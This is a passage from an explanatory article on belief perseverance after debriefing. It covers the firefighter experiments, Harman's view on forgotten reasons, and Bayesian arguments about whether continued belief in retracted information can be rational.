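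A fifth is much less than the two thirds that remained in the 2023 firefighter study. The measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the explanation hypothesis would predict a difference in this direction. Readers who stop believing that John kicked his dog know almost nothing else about him that would support a low opinion, whereas those who stop believing in the two firefighters still know about burning buildings and can easily find reasons why boldness would help in one.

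### Is perseverance a mistake?

Anderson and colleagues allowed that an individual student might be right to keep her belief, since worthless data can lead someone to think of a real mechanism. But they argued that the process could not have made beliefs more accurate in general. The two groups read different cases, assigned at random, and came away with opposite beliefs, and the true relationship cannot be both more positive and more negative than the students had first supposed.

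The philosopher Gilbert Harman, who discussed debriefing experiments in *Change in View* (1986), took a more lenient view of the individual. People do not usually remember why they came to believe something, and he argued that they have no duty to, since keeping a record of the grounds for every belief would clutter the mind for little benefit. In his view, a person should abandon a belief if she thinks her reasons for it were bad, but she need not do so merely because she cannot remember her original reasons.

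This works best for beliefs formed long ago. The firefighter students learned within the same session that the cases were fictitious, and could hardly have forgotten where the idea came from. But in interviews afterwards they said that the relationship simply seemed correct and that the cases had little to do with it. One student in a positive group doubted that the experiment could work, because "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative." These students may have been blameless by Harman's standard, because they sincerely thought they had other reasons for their belief.

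The students did have other reasons, but they had looked for them on only one side. How much a reason should raise a person's confidence depends on whether they would have found an equally good one for the opposite view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student has a 90 percent chance of thinking of a plausible argument for a positive relationship if the relationship really is positive, and an 85 percent chance if it is negative. Finding one should raise her confidence in a positive relationship from 50 percent to about 51. If the students made a mistake, it was to treat an argument that almost anyone could have produced as strong evidence. Anderson's inoculation technique targets this mistake.

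Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, offer a different defence of people who go on using retracted information. They treat a report and its retraction as contradictory testimony, so a reader who is unsure which source to trust should keep some of her original belief. On average, the 101 people in their experiment accepted the assumptions that make this reasonable and lowered their trust in sources that contradicted each other. Very few individuals could carry out the full calculation, so the average may look more rational than the people in it. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2025), in *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, say more simply that continued influence is rational when the source of the retraction is less credible than the source of the original claim.

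A rough calculation shows that this explains little of the firefighter result. Suppose a student would be 80 percent confident in the relationship if the cases were real and 50 percent confident without them. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the debriefing was a lie, she should end at 53 percent, keeping a tenth of the 30-point change. In general, the share of the change she may keep equals the probability she gives to the cases being real.

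If the students' predictions about new test items are a fair stand-in for confidence, those who wrote no explanation kept about 45 percent of the gap, and those who wrote one kept about 84 percent. Distrust alone could justify the second figure only if those students thought the debriefing was probably false, but none of them voiced suspicion when the experimenters asked. Writing a paragraph about firefighters also gives nobody a reason to think an experimenter is lying, so distrust cannot explain why the students who wrote one kept so much more of their belief.
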